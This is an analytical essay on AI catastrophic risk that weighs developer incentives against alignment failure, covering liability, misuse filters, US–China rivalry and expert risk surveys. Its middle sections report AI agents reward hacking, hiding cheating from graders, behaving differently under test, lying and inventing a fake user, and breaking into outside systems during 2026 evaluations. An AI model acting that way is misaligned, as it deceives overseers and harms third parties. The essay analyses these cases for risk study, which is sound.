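Compulsory insurance could make AI developers pay for danger before an accident happens. An insurer that might lose billions has reason to inspect a developer and raise its premium or refuse cover. American law has required nuclear operators to carry insurance since 1957. After a serious accident at one plant, the operators of all the others must contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion, so each has a financial reason to care about the others' safety. But the law also caps what victims can recover from the industry, which means the public would bear the remaining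 losses from the largest disasters. Insurance would probably work for AI accidents that cause billions of dollars in damage, but it would do little about those that cause trillions.

Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes a way for liability to cover larger dangers. When an AI system causes a small harm that could have been far worse, a court would add punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe. If releasing the system had carried a one-in-a-million chance of a $100 trillion disaster, the expected loss would be $100 million. Developers would then pay for such risks before a catastrophe could bankrupt them or destroy the courts. This would be difficult because judges would have to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and experts' estimates differ by large factors.

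### Keeping dangerous help from attackers

Neither liability nor a speed limit would stop someone who wants to commit mass murder. The most direct remedies for misuse are to make models refuse dangerous requests and to limit who can use the strongest models. There is fair evidence that filters work. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), filtering users' prompts and the model's answers cut the success rate of attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 per cent. Refusals of harmless requests rose slightly, and running costs rose by about 24 per cent.

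A persistent attacker could still get through. If each attempt had an independent 4.4 per cent chance of success, 50 attempts would succeed at least once 89 per cent of the time. Developers therefore also need to notice repeated attempts and close the accounts making them. Anthropic is applying the same idea before the model reaches the public. It has paused general releases and says the pause will last until its filters improve.

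An attacker who can run a model privately can remove its filters. This makes the decision to publish a dangerous model's weights unusually hard to correct, which is a good reason for outside testing before publication. Governments can also guard the later steps of an attack, for example by having companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. This check works whichever AI model the customer used.

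### A common rule and the fear of China

In the formal models, one developer's restraint removes only part of the danger, so developers in a race need a rule that applies to all of them. Each company would also need proof that the others were following it. Embedded evaluators could confirm, for example, that a developer had gone 90 days without using its newest model for capability research, without revealing what the research was.

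Many in Washington fear that any such rule would let China take the lead. The administration's strategy, AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, relies on removing regulations. It also includes a review of past actions by the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency that Karpf wants to act more aggressively against AI companies. Amodei shares the fear about China, but thinks the United States can still take reasonable precautions. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China.

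By the formula above, a 90-day wait for a model that doubled the speed of research would lose 45 days. Four such waits would lose about six months, the low end of that lead. Four 14-day waits would lose 28 days. The fear is therefore exaggerated for the rule Anthropic has adopted, but reasonable for the stricter one Amodei wants, unless Chinese progress also slows. Tighter export controls on chips might slow it, and Amodei supports three bills to that end. Chinese developers who learn by copying American models would also have less to copy.

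An agreement with China would remove more of the danger than a lead that might last only months, but it would need inspections that both sides trusted. Rivals have managed this before. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. But the treaty collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of building a forbidden missile. Inspectors of AI laboratories might also learn secrets that would help their own country's developers.

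Governments could start with a smaller measure, such as a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards one with China. After an escape like the one in July, a phone call could keep one government from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack, though the hotline would not slow AI development in either country.

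## Is this a rival to the accident account, or part of it?

Audits, liability and speed limits give developers reasons to be careful, but a careful developer also has to know how to make powerful AI safe. People who worry mainly about accidents doubt that anyone knows how to do this yet. They think a developer with good intentions, plenty of money and no rivals could still build a system it could not control.

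### How a careful developer could lose control

Paul Christiano gave a forceful version of this account at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Christiano helped invent a widely used method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he had joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation two months earlier. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) quotes his warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems would be in charge on Earth as humans are now, and that a president who wanted to stop them would have no more success than an ordinary person trying to stop the US military.

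His argument begins with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for a high score, though the score only approximates what the developer wants. Suppose a model can honestly solve 60 of 100 tasks. If it cheats on the other 40 and the grader catches 30 of those attempts, it scores 70, so training favours cheating. The developer could subtract half a point for each cheat it catches, which would lower the cheating model's score to 55, below the 60 it would get honestly. But a model that could predict which ten attempts the grader would miss could cheat on those alone and still score 70, so training would favour models that cheat only when they won't be caught.

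OpenAI has seen the beginning of this process. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit flaws in their surroundings when their proper tools failed. One agent, asked to recreate a program, got access to the original, copied the answer and received a reward for success.

Better graders would catch more of this, but people may be unable to grade a system much more capable than they are. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who hosts the lectures, compared the problem to asking a five-year-old to supervise a tough adult. Tests have a similar weakness. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour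 to suit the evaluator. A developer could therefore run every test it knew, get good results and release a dangerous system in good faith.

The last part of the argument goes from AI cheating on tasks to AI resisting people. A system that pursues rewards, or something related to them, may get more of what it pursues if nobody can correct it or switch it off. In a September statement that the Chinese news site ifeng reported, Christiano wrote that reinforcement learning could in theory lead agents to undermine human control, seek power and hide their tracks. He thought recent incidents showed that this was more than theoretical. In Toronto he added that such a system could recruit human allies. It could also confuse the public about whether AI, a company or the government was causing the trouble, which would make it harder for a government to shut the system down.

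The evidence for the cheating is much better than the evidence for the takeover. Field describes one of Christiano's examples, in which a Claude agent being tested by the UK's AI Security Institute lied to people who were blocking its task and invented a second user to support it. That behaviour is alarming, but it does not show that an AI system could defeat a government. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue more generally in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step on a path to catastrophe does not automatically support the whole path.

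Christiano's forecast also depends on what people do. Wilkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* that Christiano put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and that it would be significantly above 10 per cent if developers took no precautions that slowed them down.

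So a leading proponent of the accident account thinks the danger varies greatly with developers' haste. He also told Patel that slowing down would have serious drawbacks, partly because someone might steal a powerful model while its developer held it back. The argument about training explains why a powerful system might be dangerous, but not why a company that understood the argument would still build one.

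### Can a known risk cause an accident?

David Krueger, the AI researcher who testified to Canada's parliament about developers' motives, thinks "accident" is the wrong word. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he argued that it makes a catastrophe sound unpredictable when the risk is obvious and people have failed to take it seriously. In the discussion below the post, he wrote that "A known side-effect is not an accident." By that standard, if a company knows it may lose control of its next model and trains it anyway, a loss of control would not be an accident.

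Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought the word "structural" was more likely to let people escape blame, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation did anything wrong. Krueger accepted that this was a good point, but still worried that people who hear "accident" will conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful.

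The 737 MAX gives some support to both views. Prosecutors and shareholders took legal action against Boeing even though the crashes were called accidents. But even if Boeing's engineers had been more careful, the company would still have stood to lose money if pilots needed more training.

Another researcher, Steven Byrnes, wanted to keep some term for a catastrophe that the people who switched on the AI did not want. He finds that newcomers often assume a warning about AI killing everyone must be about someone using it to kill, even when he repeatedly tells them otherwise. A commenter suggested "recklessness" instead of "accident", but Rob Bensinger thought researchers who did not feel reckless at work would assume the warning did not apply to them.

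Bensinger also raised the case of someone who tries to become a dictator using AI but fails to align it. He would call this an accident, because the plotter's wishes make no difference once the AI is out of control. That label is reasonable for an engineer who wants to know how the system failed, but it leaves out why the plotter could get hold of such a system, which someone trying to prevent a repeat would also want to know.

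Byrnes wondered how much of his disagreement with Krueger was only about a word. Some of it was, but they also pictured the problem differently. Byrnes had drawn a chart about a single team trying to build a single AI without losing control of it. Krueger objected that people could coordinate and do without dangerous technology indefinitely. Technical work is the most urgent if somebody is certain to build the AI, but if nobody has to build it, an agreement to hold back could do as much good as a technical discovery.

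Google DeepMind took a more practical approach in a 2025 report, with Shah as first author, that groups dangers by what might prevent them. *Risk Areas*, an online summary of the report, gives four groups:

- Misuse: a user tells an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: an AI system knowingly does something its developer did not intend.
- Mistakes: an AI system causes harm without knowing that it will, for example by overloading a power line that needed maintenance.
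- Structural risks: many people, organisations or AI systems together cause harm that nobody could have prevented by changing one person's behaviour or one system.

The report concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It leaves mistakes to standard safety engineering and leaves structural risks for society as a whole to address, which makes sense for a document about what a developer's technical staff can do.

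These definitions can hide the role of incentives, though. Suppose competition leads a company to rush out a misaligned model, which then escapes. Aligning the model would have prevented the disaster, so the case counts as misalignment rather than structural risk, however strong the competition was. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's approach avoids this problem because it treats structure as a way of looking at any danger. The definition of misuse also has a gap. If a chief executive secretly trained a model to help him seize power, the case would not count as misuse, because no user would be defying the developer, or as misalignment, because the model would be doing what its developer intended.

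### The agents that left their tests

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their agents had got into other organisations' computers during tests. These breaches are a good test of the categories because they raise separate questions about what the agents did, what the developers knew and what pressure they were under.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and also got into some of OpenAI's own systems. The break-in looks like misalignment, since nobody had asked the agents to attack anyone. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word "rogue" in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), saying the agent had done what its makers asked, but by cheating. The accident account would predict this, because training for high scores can produce a system that breaks in somewhere to get a better score,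 without malice or rebellion.

Anthropic's cases are harder to classify. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, which the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious. In all four cases, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected Claude to the real internet.

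If Claude took those instructions at face value, it made a mistake in DeepMind's terms. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. If motivated reasoning here means that the models explained away signs that their targets were real, misalignment is the better description. Which category applies depends on what a model had worked out about its situation, which is hard even for its developer to establish.

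A better-sealed environment would have stopped Anthropic's four incidents whatever the model was like. But in the AI Security Institute's test, the evaluators had deliberately given the model internet access, so only a better-behaved model or closer supervision would have helped.

OpenAI had warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face in July. According to Axios, an internal team saw agents accessing the internet without permission around the end of May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty decided the test did not have to stop. OpenAI later wrote that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to a faster response. Anthropic had also described both of its models' bad tendencies in earlier safety documents.

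OpenAI's conduct looks more like negligence than pure accident on the lawyers' scale. It does not look like a risk taken knowingly, because there is no sign that the staff on duty expected the agents to break into another company. Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were, and a monitoring team that sees a hundred harmless alerts may reasonably misjudge the next one.

There is little evidence about pressure. Nothing in Axios' account of OpenAI's technical report suggests that staff continued the test to keep up with a rival or to save money. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the internet connection in Anthropic's first three incidents resulted from a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner. Anthropic had also deliberately switched off its models' cybersecurity safeguards, which is standard practice when testing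 what a model could do without them.

Meta has said that its models also hacked real systems during testing. All three companies might have had this problem because they were under the same pressure to test quickly. But they ran similar tests and may have trained their models in similar ways, so the breaches could have happened without any race. The breaches are therefore strong evidence for the early steps of the accident account but weak evidence about incentives. The most useful new evidence would be a record of what OpenAI would have lost by stopping the test on 27 June, and the planned European investigations might uncover one.

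### Solving one problem without the other

We can compare the two accounts by imagining that people have solved one problem but not the other. In the next table, good incentives reward developers and governments for being careful, and bad incentives reward them for taking risks with other people's lives.

| | Good incentives | Bad incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment solved | Ordinary mistakes remain, along with the few people who want to do harm whatever it costs them | Obedient AI serves criminals, aspiring dictators and states at war, and some developers skip safety methods that slow them down |
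| Alignment unsolved | Developers want to wait until AI is safe, but misleading tests may persuade them too early that it is | Developers build systems they know they may not control, and explain away the warnings |

People lose control of an AI system only if the system has a dangerous flaw and its developer runs it anyway, having missed the flaw or accepted the risk. The chance of disaster is the chance that the system has such a flaw multiplied by the chance that the developer runs a flawed system, which is why bad incentives and unsolved alignment are much worse together than either is alone.

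Suppose a powerful new system has a 20 per cent chance of a dangerous flaw if alignment is unsolved and a 2 per cent chance if it is solved. Suppose also that a developer with bad incentives would run a flawed system 50 per cent of the time, and one with good incentives 5 per cent of the time. These invented numbers give the following chances of disaster:

| | Good incentives | Bad incentives |
|---|---|---|
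| Alignment solved | 0.1% | 1% |
| Alignment unsolved | 1% | 10% |

Starting from the worst case, either solving alignment or fixing incentives would lower the danger from 10 to 1 per cent, so unsolved alignment and bad incentives are each responsible for 90 per cent of it. These shares add up to 180 per cent because most of the danger requires both causes and is counted under each. People who agree on all the facts can therefore still disagree about whether AI risk is mostly technical or mostly human.

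They may still disagree about some facts. The most questionable number in the example is the 5 per cent for a developer with good incentives. If models behave well whenever they recognise a test, a developer who wanted to find the flaw might still miss it and run the system 40 per cent of the time. Better incentives would then lower the danger only from 10 to 8 per cent. Someone who believes this will think that greed and racing are not the main problem.

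A good reply is that if a developer knew its tests were so unreliable, it could refuse to run the system until someone invented better ones. It could wait for years if its rivals waited too, so unreliable tests make a shared rule more valuable. But this works only if developers realise their tests are poor. On the accident account, the most dangerous case is a developer that is careful but wrongly confident, and no change in incentives would fully remove that danger.

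Misuse does not fit the multiplication. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that it can begin with a system that works exactly as intended, and they warn against combining every path to catastrophe in a single equation. Suppose misuse adds 3 percentage points to the risk whether or not anyone has solved alignment. The risk in the worst case then rises from 10 to about 13 per cent. Solving alignment lowers it to about 4 per cent, and misuse accounts for three-quarters of that.

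Progress on one problem can also affect the other. A company in a hurry gives its researchers less time to work on alignment, so bad incentives may keep alignment unsolved for longer. Solving alignment could also weaken restraint. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models slow down because they fear a disaster that would ruin them all, and a company that no longer feared losing control of its models would have less reason to slow down. A would-be dictator would also have more use for AI that reliably obeyed him. Solving alignment would probably still make the world much safer, but less so than the example suggests.

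### How experts rank the dangers

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to compare 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts estimated the probability of each of five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage such as the global collapse of democracy.

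The experts considered one future in which companies and governments continue as they are, and another in which they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average answers for the risks most relevant here. The 17 per cent for misaligned AI is the sum of the published 9 per cent and the published fall of eight points.

| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | Chance with practical efforts |
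|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Centralised power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | outside the top five | about 17% | 9% |

Competition is in a three-way tie for the highest severity. Its chance of leading to catastrophe is almost the same as that of misaligned AI, and the chance for deliberate attacks is somewhat higher. These differences are too small to be conclusive, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for competition runs from 12 to 21.6 per cent.

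The experts expected practical efforts to cut the danger from competition by more than half, a larger proportional drop than for any other risk in the table. Saeri and colleagues caution that their study cannot show whether the experts consider competition easier to fix than the other risks, because bigger risks have more room to fall and each expert may have imagined different policies.

A deeper problem is that the categories overlap. The study defines competitive dynamics as racing that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems. Its "dangerous capabilities" category covers harm from malicious people, misaligned AI and plain failure. If a race led a company to release a misaligned system that killed a million people, an expert could reasonably put those deaths under competition, misalignment or dangerous capabilities. The scores therefore don't measure how much of the total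 danger comes from people and how much from AI.

Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, and people who specialise in a danger may tend to think it severe. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, and neither competition nor misaligned AI was in the top five. The experts also answered months before the public learned of the breaches, and news of the breaches might have changed some minds about misalignment.

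The threshold for a catastrophe was also low, since a single bad hurricane can cost more than $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. The experts' 17 per cent for misaligned AI is therefore not an estimate of how likely the takeover that Christiano described is.

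The answers about responsibility bear more directly on incentives. The experts judged AI's users and the general public to be the most vulnerable and developers only moderately so, but they gave most of the responsibility for prevention to governments and developers of general-purpose AI. Saeri and colleagues call this moral hazard, meaning that those who could prevent the harm would suffer only part of it. They add that aviation and medicine have the same gap, which binding standards and liability help to close. These answers are informed opinion rather than measurement, but they match the premise that the people who take the risks would bear only a small part of the harm.

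A second way to compare human and AI causes is to count how often researchers write about each. The AI Risk Repository, a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, now holds 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks, according to Saeri and colleagues. For the first version in 2024, Peter Slattery and colleagues sorted 777 risks by cause. They attributed 51 per cent to AI systems and 34 per cent to people, with the rest unclear or due to something else. Intentional and unintentional harms were almost equally common, at 35 and 37 per cent.

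The first pair of figures is weak evidence for the accident account because it counts risks without measuring their size. Biased hiring software and human extinction each count as one risk. Authors borrow from earlier lists, so a popular risk can appear dozens of times without becoming more likely. A framework that divides one risk into five also gives it five times the weight. The coding assigns each risk to one main cause, so the fatal Uber crash would probably count as an AI failure, even though engineers had switched off the car's emergency brake.
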